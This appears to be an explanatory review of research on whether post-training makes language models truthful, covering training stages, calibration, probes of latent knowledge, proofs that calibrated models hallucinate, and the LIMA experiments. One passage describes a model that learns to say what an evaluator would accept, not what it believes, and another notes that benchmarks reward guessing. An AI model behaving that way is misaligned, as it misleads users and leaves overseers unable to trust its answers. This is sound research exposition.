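# Can a small amount of post-training make a language model track the truth?

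## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it in two stages. First, in pretraining, the network learns to predict the text of an enormous collection of web pages, papers and code. Post-training, a much smaller stage, then turns the network into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

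Users expect the assistant to be accurate, but it is not obvious where the accuracy would come from. A network that predicts text well has learned what people tend to write, not all of which is true. Predicting text may require the network to work out a good deal about the truth, in which case post-training only has to bring this out. Or post-training may have to build a disposition to track the truth from scratch, in which case it would be surprising if a little training were enough.

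### Two stages of training

Language models handle text as tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. During pretraining, the model reads a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, or weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour), to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers by Türkoğlu (2026), describes writing as repeated prediction, in which the model adds a token and then uses the longer text to predict another. Pretraining produces a base model, which has been trained to favour likely wording whether or not it is true.

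Post-training is everything done to a language model after pretraining. Its size relative to pretraining is easiest to see in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. For the version that reasons at length before answering, post-training used about 2.27 million example answers, 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and 105,000 further prompts. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, or one token for every 130 of pretraining. For SmolLM3, another open model, the ratio is about one to 210.

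How small post-training is depends a little on what you measure. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early assistant from 2022, it took under 2% of the computation used for pretraining, by Türkoğlu's figures. The gap is narrower in calendar time. Training the largest Olmo 3 base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine, though those nine days included repeated runs with different settings.

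The boundary between pre-training and post-training is also blurry. Before post-training the Olmo 3 base models, Ettinger and colleagues put them through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, which deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare them for post-training. So a recent base model may already have had some practice at being an assistant, which is a problem for any experiment that treats it as purely the product of predicting found text.

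Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the pretraining objective but changes the text. Developers collect prompts with example answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers token by token. Training lowers the average loss, −log *p*(*y*|*x*), where *x* is the prompt, *y* the example answer and *p* the probability that the model gives it. The loss does not measure whether *y* is true or where it came from. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, stress that developers can apply the same loss to answers that people wrote, a stronger model wrote or a search procedure found, and that these carry very different information.

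Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank answers and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model then writes new answers and is trained towards those that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both methods favour true answers only as far as the judge can recognise truth, and there need not be a human judge. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took each preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and each rejected answer from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, expecting Olmo 3 to learn from the difference in quality.

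Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with an automatic check. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a program compares each with a reference answer or runs it against tests. A typical score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In Olmo 3, training makes an answer more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below. If every answer in the group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Training cannot reward an answer that the model never writes, and the designer decides how to score "I don't know".

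### One question, five replies

Truth-tracking is a disposition to give answers that vary with what is true, even where the truth differs from the most common or plausible wording. The term comes from epistemology, where Robert Nozick held that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Truth-tracking is easy to confuse with several related ideas, and an example from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate them. The question is which well-known band made its live debut at a club called the Boardwalk, and the correct answer is Oasis. Here are five replies that models might give.

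| Reply | What lies behind it | What to call it |
|---|---|---|
| Oasis | The model names Oasis for almost any question about a British band's early days | Accurate, without truth-tracking |
| Oasis | The model names other bands for other clubs, even where Oasis would sound likelier | Accurate and truth-tracking |
| Perhaps the Stone Roses; 30% sure | Of all the replies it gives at 30%, three in ten prove correct | False, from a calibrated model |
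| The Stone Roses | Everything inside the model favours the Stone Roses | False but honest; a fabrication |
| I don't know | The model may or may not be able to produce the name | Abstention |

The first two replies are the same word. A single question can't show whether a model tracks the truth, because truth-tracking is a pattern across questions. The informative questions are those where the popular answer is wrong.

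A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. A model that gets 40% of questions right and attaches "40% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to believe. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats selective prediction as a separate measure, which tests whether discarding the lowest-confidence answers also removes the errors.

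*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) uses "honesty" as an umbrella term for several overlapping ideas, including self-knowledge and non-deceptiveness. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines honesty more strictly as saying what one believes to be true, and distinguishes it from truthfulness, which is saying what is true. The strict definition is the useful one here, although it requires some stand-in for what a language model believes. Fabrication means a confident false statement offered as fact. Most papers call this hallucination, a word that some researchers also use for adding material absent from a supplied document.

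### Four parts of factual behaviour

To answer the Boardwalk question well, or decline it for a good reason, a model must meet several conditions. The fact must be in its weights (encoding), and the model must be able to produce it when people ask in different ways (recall). A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether encoding or recall failed.

Calderon and colleagues distinguish encoded facts from known ones by the model's behaviour alone. They show the model the source passage, cut off just before the name, and ask it to continue. In a second task, they end the same passage with a question. A fact counts as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable replies to either task are correct. It counts as known if the model meets the same threshold on each of four further questions, which vary the wording and reverse the direction. For example, a model might state where Oasis played their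 first gig but fail to name the band when given the club.

Experiments on fine-tuning often use a simpler division between known and unknown facts. Some researchers prompt the model repeatedly before training it and count a fact as known if the model can produce it. Others assume that any model knows what is in Wikipedia, but Li, Yang and colleagues object that models do not retain everything in their pretraining text. Prompting is the better method, but a fact it classes as unknown may still be encoded in the model.

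The remaining parts concern the model's grip on its own state. One is telling whether it knows the answer, which Li, Yang and colleagues call self-knowledge. The other is saying so. A model could carry an internal signal that separates the questions it can answer from those it cannot, and still answer all of them in the same confident tone. (Li, Yang and colleagues use a wider term, self-expression, for stating faithfully whatever the model knows.)

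"Post-training improves truthfulness" can refer to a change in any of these parts. Suppose a base model answers 100 questions, 40 correctly and 60 falsely, and that after post-training only 20 answers are false. The model might now get 80 right because it has stored new facts or recalls old ones better, or it might still get 40 right and say "I don't know" to 40 others without having learned any facts. A benchmark that counts only false answers would give both models the same score. Even a model that declined 40 questions at random would score better than the base model, because on average it would give 36 false answers instead of 60, although its correct answers would also fall from 40 to 24.

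### Surfacing and instilling

Post-training surfaces an ability if the base model already had it and the training makes it show in the answers, and instils an ability if the base model did not have it. Li and Liu call these elicitation and creation, while Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, call them eliciting and teaching. The strongest version of the view that post-training surfaces abilities is the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining and post-training teaches the model which format and style to use.

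A better score does not settle the matter, however large the improvement. Li and Liu show why for reinforcement learning of a common kind, which maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If *p*₀ is the base model's probability for an answer, *R* its reward and β the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

*q*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*R*(*x*,*y*)/β).

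So training multiplies the base model's existing probabilities. Suppose a base model gives the true answer once in a thousand tries, the true answer earns 1 and every other answer earns 0, and β is 0.1. The factor for the true answer is then about 22,000, and its probability rises from 0.1% to roughly 96%. On a benchmark this would look like a new ability, though the base model could already produce the answer. The formula does not cover all reinforcement learning, however. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, left out the penalty when they trained Olmo 3.

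A language model gives every string of tokens some probability above zero, so in principle no output is ever new. Li and Liu instead ask what the base model can produce within a realistic number of attempts. What counts as new then depends on that number, which seems unavoidable to me.

### Five tests and their limits

The most direct test is to look for the ability in the base model, either by putting worked examples in the prompt or by sampling many answers to the same question. If the base model then performs as well as the trained one, post-training did not create the ability. A failure is weaker evidence, since a different prompt might have worked. With factual questions, sampling can also produce the right answer by luck. If researchers ask for a birth year two hundred times, the right year may well appear by chance, so it is evidence that the model knows the answer only if it appears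 more often than equally plausible false years.

Researchers can also bypass the model's answers and train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal activations. The classifier's simplicity matters because, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues note, the activations in theory preserve all the information in the model's input, so the interesting question is which information is easy to extract. Calderon and colleagues consider it an open question how reliably researchers can show that a model encodes a fact by examining its internals. A successful probe also shows nothing about the readout, the process that turns information inside the model into its answer, because information can be present in the activations without affecting what the model writes.

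Another test is whether training on some topics carries over to others. If examples about geography make a model more accurate about medicine, the cause must be something more general than the geography facts. This is good evidence against rote learning, but weaker evidence that post-training surfaced an ability the model already had, because a general skill instilled by post-training would carry over too.

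Friedl and colleagues add a deeper difficulty. Even if developers reward only correct answers and their feedback is never wrong, the result may be either a model that reports what it believes or one that predicts what the evaluator would accept. The two models behave differently only on questions that the evaluator would get wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest model. Carry-over between topics with reliable answer keys therefore cannot show what happens on topics without them.

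If performance levels off after a few training examples, that suggests training is surfacing an ability the model already has. The examples then only have to show which behaviour the developer wants. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct replies, among them "4" and "A simple addition problem", and one example may be enough to show which kind the developer wants. Teaching separate facts takes more examples, because learning one does not supply the next. Someone who draws at random from 1,000 facts needs about 7,500 draws, on average, to see them all.

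The way accuracy changes with more training data is only loose evidence of whether training drew out a latent ability or taught a new one. Accuracy can rise in both cases, and a latent ability can look exactly like an absent one before training starts. Donoway and colleagues also warn that models learn the format of an answer before the capability, so accuracy may jump and then flatten just because the model has learned the format. A slow rise is also ambiguous, since poor examples would produce one even if the ability was latent.

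A stricter test is whether the training data could have contained the information. A thousand yes-or-no labels hold at most 1,000 bits. If training on those labels took a model from chance to perfection on 10,000 unrelated four-choice questions, the 20,000 bits in the answers must have come from somewhere else, probably the base model. The test can't show that training taught an ability, because data that could have taught it may only have brought out what the base model already had. This makes the test less useful for ordinary SFT sets, whose long written answers have plenty of room for new information.

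Vergara-Browne and colleagues turn this idea into a quantity, task complexity: the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. With access to a model's weights θ, it is

*C*(*T*_δ | θ) = min { length(*P*) : score of *P* with θ on task *T* ≥ δ }.

If the shortest program that performs a task is long without the model and short with it, the model already held most of what the task requires. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything is short with or without the model, so its length is not evidence of what the model learned in pretraining. No one can compute the minimum length, but any working program sets an upper limit on it, so experiments can show that a little information was enough but not that a lot was necessary. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to name a length below which adaptation counts as superficial because they see no principled way to choose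 one.

Finally, researchers can compare the model's internals before and after training. If disabling the components that the base model used for recall also disables recall in the trained model, post-training probably kept those components and changed how the model uses them. However, the tools for making this comparison can be unreliable. Vergara-Browne and colleagues first tried to study adaptation with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into separate features, but gave up after some months. Training autoencoders on the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) led to vastly different features, so a difference between base and trained models could have come from the autoencoders rather than the training. Reuse is also a matter of degree, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and even a wholly new skill will use some of the base model's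 components.

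## 2021–2022: What predicting text rewards, and what base models already knew

Pretraining rewards truth to some extent, as its loss shows, so an assistant's ability to track the truth need not come entirely from post-training. It would have to if pretraining never rewarded truth, which sounds plausible because a base model learns from text that nobody has labelled true or false. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI article for general readers, uses this lack of labels to explain where fabrication starts.

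### What the loss rewards

Pretraining lowers the model's average loss on the next token. For a text *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ the loss is

*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave it 100% loses nothing, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

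Suppose 70% of texts continue a sentence truthfully and 30% continue it with a myth, and that each continuation is, for simplicity, a single token. A model that predicts 70/30 has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61 nats. A model that gives the truth 99% and the myth 1% has almost no loss on the truthful texts but a loss of 4.6 nats on each of the others, for an average of about 1.39. Training would therefore push the second model towards 70/30, the prediction with the lowest average loss. If 70% of the texts contained the myth instead, the best prediction would give the myth 70%, even though it is false.

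A model can get a lower loss if it can tell sources apart. Suppose half of those texts are medical reference works, which give the truth 95% of the time, and half are forum posts, which give it 45% of the time, so the average is still 70%. A model that predicts 95/5 in the reference works and 45/55 on the forums has an average loss of about 0.44 nats, compared with 0.61 for a model that ignores the source. To get the lower loss, it has to recognize what kind of text it is reading and learn which answer careful sources give. So the loss rewards truth in contexts that look reliable but still rewards the myth on the forums.

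How a base model responds to a user's question to an assistant depends on whether the question more closely resembles a reference work or a forum post.

### Popular myths and larger models

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions about subjects ranging from health and law to conspiracy theories. Some people answer each question falsely because of a popular misconception. The questions were meant to expose imitative falsehoods, the paper's term for false answers that a model gives because such answers are likely in its training text. Their main target was the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which has 175 billion parameters. The researchers drafted questions, discarded those that GPT-3 consistently got right, and kept 437. They then used this experience to write another 380, which they did not test on the model.

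An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was truthful. With the best prompt, GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. For answers that were both true and informative, the figures were 21% and 87%. Changing the prompt made a large difference to how often GPT-3's answers were truthful but not to how often they were both true and informative, so most of the improvement came from answers that asserted very little.

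Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in GPT-Neo/J, a family of open models, was 17% less truthful than a model about 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

The training loss could produce this result, because a larger model fits its training text more closely and so is more likely to repeat a myth when the myth is the likeliest continuation. Lin and colleagues also considered whether they had just found wordings that large models handle badly, since they had chosen many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong. They changed one to three words in each question to make ordinary trivia questions of the same form, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these. Paraphrasing the original questions changed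 the results little. The GPT-Neo/J models, which weren't used to select the questions, showed the same trend as GPT-3. Lin and colleagues conceded that a weakness related to meaning rather than wording was harder to rule out.

The scores are for 2021 models and are long out of date. They also don't show that those models lacked information about which answers were true. In a multiple-choice version of the test, which compared the probabilities that models gave to true and false answers, no model did significantly better than guessing. But this version scored each answer separately, by how likely the model was to write it, which favors anything that people write often.

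*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, tested models on the same questions in a format that removes much of this advantage. The prompt listed the possible answers with letters, and the model chose a letter. Larger models no longer did worse, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated. The earlier test used different models, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a base model that would write the myth when given only the question may assign a reasonable probability to the truth when it sees both answers.

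### Judging its own answers

The Anthropic researchers worked almost entirely with base models, which makes their results unusually relevant here. On a wide range of multiple-choice tests, calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Comparing concrete options was apparently easier for the models than judging each one on its own.

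For open questions, they had the model write an answer, then showed it that answer and asked whether it was true or false. They call the probability the model gave to "true" P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were correct far more often than the model's answers in general. This gap widened as models grew. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, at least on tasks with short answers.

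The model's weights did not change, and twenty examples of other questions could not have given the model the information it needed to judge whether its answer to a new question was right. That information must already have been in the base model, and the examples showed the model how to report it. This is the clearest case of surfacing among the experiments of this period.

A second experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the fraction that were correct as the target. They scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor ranks a question the model can answer above one it cannot; guessing gives 0.5. Here are the largest model's scores after training on trivia alone and after training on four kinds of task.

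| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Learning to predict success on trivia carried over very well to arithmetic and rather poorly to stories. On the new tasks, the predictions were often badly calibrated even where they ranked questions well. Because the training adjusted all of the model's weights, it may have brought out an ability the model already had, or it may have partly taught that ability.

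The researchers also raise the concern that the predictor might have learned which questions are hard for everyone, rather than which are hard for this model. They compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data, and found each somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. This is evidence of a little self-knowledge.

### Looking for truth in the activations

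All of this still depends on the model's replies or on labelled data. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without both. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two versions of it, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". It records the activations for each and subtracts the average of each group, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves give nothing away. It then trains a probe that assigns the two versions probabilities of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, by minimising

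(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The formula doesn't use the correct answers. Its first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. Its second is small when one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probe trained without labels was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment to balance the two options. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained much information that neither the models' answers nor the first probe captured.

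Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This did little harm to most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seems to have held information about the right answers that its output didn't reflect. Burns and colleagues caution, however, that correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models, so the prefix may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy simply by being unfamiliar.

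These averages overstate how well base models did. UnifiedQA had already been fine-tuned on question answering, and two other models were versions fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-J is the clearest base model in the set. For GPT-J, the unlabelled probe reached 61.7%, the model's answers 56.0% and the labelled probe 78.1%, on tests where guessing gives 50%. Several of the datasets also had little to do with facts, since their questions were about whether a review was positive or an article's topic.

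A deeper problem is that things other than truth can satisfy the formula. Most people would also accept one version of a question and reject the other, so a probe that tracked popular belief would satisfy it just as well, and these datasets weren't built to distinguish popular belief from truth.

### Why prediction might produce a sense of truth

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why a network might contain a truth-like signal, which is close to the example of the reference works and the forums. No source in the training text is right about everything, but sources that are careful about one subject tend to be careful about others, and they share features such as a formal style. A model that can identify which group of sources a text comes from can make better predictions on every subject. Joshi and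 colleagues call what such a group has in common a persona, and suggest that fine-tuning on true answers steers the model towards a truthful persona it has already learned.

They tested this on Alpaca, a small model that had already had some instruction training. A probe given only Alpaca's activations for a question, before it began to answer, could predict somewhat better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. The share of answers rated truthful rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not help. A fifth of the data worked as well as four fifths, and truthfulness improved nearly as much on categories of question they left out of training as on the others.

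This is what one would expect if post-training surfaces truthfulness. However, Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so Alpaca may have learned to contradict the question. This worry is more serious because truthful answers on a separate set of misconceptions rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on *false* answers did carry over to that set, cutting truthful answers to 31%.

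To test whether the grouping of sources matters, Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, and each equation came from one of several "agents". In one version of the data, two agents were mostly right about every operator and two were mostly wrong. In the other, each agent was right about different operators. Probes predicted truthful answers more accurately in the first version, even for operators the probes had not been trained on. The models could also extend an agent's truthfulness to operators they had never seen that agent use, but only when the data contained a consistently truthful group.

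Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show that even less structure will do. Their account needs no shared style, only a tendency for true statements to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones. In their artificial data, every example contains two facts. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both answers are random. A model that notices an error in the first fact can stop expecting the correct answer to the second, and when there are very many possible answers this lowers its loss by

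*H*(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ),

which reaches a maximum of 0.69 nats when half of the examples are true.

They could also see how a network with a single layer does it. The network first memorises which answer belongs to which subject, and later learns to compare the memorised answer with the one in the text. When the two match, they partly cancel, leaving a shorter vector of activations than when they differ and both remain. A standard operation called layer normalisation then rescales every vector to the same length, which makes the network's next prediction more confident after a true statement than after a false one. The rescaling also puts true and false statements on opposite sides of a plane, so a simple probe can separate them.

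In this model, "truth" is the answer that most often accompanies a subject in the training data, so a myth that most texts repeat would count as true. The evidence that real falsehoods cluster is thin. Ravfogel and colleagues use a collection of news articles with labels for whether events happened, and find that two events from the same article are both "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels record how a text presents an event, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would contain a "false" event without containing a falsehood.

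Neither account settles what happens when true and false answers are equally common and nothing about the source sets them apart. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared exactly twice, solved once correctly and once wrongly. The usual measure, whether the model prefers the correct solution to one particular wrong one, turns out to be misleading. A model that merely copies frequencies gives half of its probability to the correct solution and spreads the other half over many possible errors, so the correct solution beats any one of them. Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of all the errors:

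share = *p*(correct) / (*p*(correct) + Σ *p*(error)).

A model that only copies frequencies now scores exactly 50%. When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters, and smaller models showed no preference for it. Under the old measure, the 59.0% would have been 87.4%. When the errors came from one consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the length of the solutions. In larger models, with up to about three billion parameters, the correct solution's share fell from 5 points above 50% to 7 points below it once the model could learn which error to expect.

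One consistent rule, which got only the first multiplication in each solution wrong, did lose slightly to the truth, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it. It is also unclear why truth beats random errors. Krestnikov suspected that correct solutions are easier to compress, but the two experiments meant to show this turned out to measure something else. The models were small and trained on artificial mathematics, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. Prediction gave truth a modest advantage over random errors and generally none over systematic ones. Popular myths are much more like systematic errors, since people repeat them in the same form.

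### Errors that clean text would not remove

Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that better text would not fix this, even if every training document were true. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which don't follow from any rule, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. A model can know such a fact only if it has seen it.

To estimate how many facts the model has not seen, they use a statistical idea from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 200 of the 1,000 birthday statements in a collection are about people whose birthdays appear only once in it, then roughly 20% of further birthday statements will be about someone new. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell the few true ones from the many false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

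*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind OpenAI's article, reaches a more general result by considering an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that predicted text well and wrote only valid statements could be used to make this judgment. So wherever validity is hard to judge, a model that predicts text well must make mistakes when it writes.

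Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. The test for "is it valid?" takes half of its examples from the training distribution, which contains only valid statements, and half at random from *E*. Any base model can serve as a classifier here: it accepts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

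err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The left side, err, is the probability that the base model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test examples that the classifier gets wrong. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total the training distribution gives them.

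The reasoning behind the bound is short:

1. Each half of the test carries half of the weight, so 2 · err_iiv is the share of random errors that the classifier accepts plus the share of valid text that it rejects.
2. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|. The share of errors accepted is therefore no larger than the model's probability of generating one of them.
3. If the classifier rejects some share of the valid text, the model must generate rejected statements at about the same rate, give or take δ. Valid statements can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this output, because there are |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest consists of errors.

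Adding the last two steps gives the bound. The bound is useful only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling all of them up or down together would lower the loss, and training should find such a simple improvement. Minimizing the loss, which made 70/30 the best prediction in the earlier example, therefore also makes these errors hard to avoid.

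Birthdays illustrate the bound. For a person whose birthday is not in the training text, there are 364 false dates, one true date and the valid reply "I don't know". The final version of the paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explains in its supplement why no classifier can succeed here. The training text carries no information about the date, so we can treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training. Any classifier then gets, on average, half of the test wrong for this person. If such people account for 20% of birthday statements, err_iiv is at least about 10%, and doubling it gives an error rate of about 20%.

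The deductions are small in this case. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| subtracts 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The allowance for sampling error, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, subtracts about 1.5 points for a hundred million training examples, though for small collections it would be larger than the bound itself. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least 18% wrong.

The unavoidable errors are about facts the model has never seen. It may have memorised every fact it saw once, but the number of those facts matters because it indicates how many others the model has never seen.

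The theorem about arbitrary facts assumes error-free training text, independent answers, and a single way of stating each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect a higher error rate when these assumptions don't hold. But the theorem doesn't cover every kind of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to fabricate facts that appear many times in its training text, or facts that follow from rules, such as sums. Most books and articles are mentioned more than once, so made-up references need another explanation, perhaps that the model was too small to store all the real ones.

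Most importantly for post-training, the bound doesn't force a model that abstains to make errors. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make none, but it would predict text so badly that δ would be large and the bound would permit an error rate of zero. The same is true of a more useful system that looks up answers in a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise declines. Kalai and colleagues conclude that these errors are inevitable only for base models, and that they persist in finished assistants largely because benchmarks reward guessing.

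A base model sometimes writes "I don't know" because people do. But its loss rewards it for writing the phrase as often as the people who wrote its training text would in that context, which depends on what they knew. An assistant needs to use the phrase when the model itself lacks the answer, and the pretraining loss doesn't require that.

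## 2023: The claim that a thousand examples are enough

By early 2023, assistants usually went through a great deal of post-training. Researchers had built instruction sets with millions of examples, and companies collected human judgments on a similar scale. But much of this work might be unnecessary if base models had already learnt as much as the experiments of 2022 suggested. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made this idea into a general claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis. They wrote that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

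"Alignment" here means post-training in general. A subdistribution of formats is a subset of the kinds of text that a base model can write. Given a question, a base model may answer it, repeat it or add five more questions, since all of these occur in its training text. Under the hypothesis, post-training teaches the model to answer it. Zhou and colleagues drew a testable corollary, that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

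### LIMA

The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's open base model, on 1,000 examples totaling about 750,000 tokens. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. Two years later, Olmo 3's post-training used about 60,000 times as many tokens.

Of the 1,000 examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, 200 were wikiHow articles and 150 were stories from a Reddit forum. Another 50 came from a collection of language tasks, and the researchers wrote the last 200 themselves. They wanted the prompts to vary but the answers to share one style. From Stack Exchange they took only top answers with a score of at least 10, so voters had already done some accuracy checking. Their other filters were about form and removed answers that were very short or very long, used "I", or referred to other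 answers.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA with five other models on 300 prompts. Each time, they saw LIMA's answer and one other model's, and either chose the better one or said that neither was significantly better.

| Other model | LIMA better | Neither | Other model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
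| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The comparison with Alpaca is the most informative of the five. Zhou and colleagues trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples, starting from the same LLaMA base as LIMA, so weaker pretraining can't explain why it lost. The other four models had different base models, so LIMA's loss to GPT-4 and its win over DaVinci003 may be due more to differences in pretraining than to LIMA's thousand examples. Alpaca's training data also differed from LIMA's in more than size, because an older OpenAI model had written the answers and they were much shorter.

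Zhou and colleagues tested quantity and quality separately by training a smaller LLaMA, with seven billion parameters, on different sets of examples and having ChatGPT grade the answers from 1 to 6. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold made no visible difference. Filtering them for quality and style, while keeping the number at 2,000, raised the average grade by half a point. Stack Exchange's varied prompts also worked better than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something, though the two sites differ in other ways.

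The best evidence that fine-tuning surfaces abilities a model already has is a small experiment on conversation. LIMA was trained on examples with a single question and answer, and in ten test conversations it failed on 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 example dialogues and retrained from the base model. The new version failed on one of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues are far too few to teach a network how conversation works, but they could easily be enough to get it to converse if it already had the ability.

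### Better answers, worse prediction

Perplexity expresses a model's average loss as a number of options, so a model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA's perplexity on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples outside its training set got worse as training went on, which normally means that a model is overfitting. But ChatGPT's grades for LIMA's answers went up, so the researchers chose when to stop training by reading the model's answers to 50 spare prompts.

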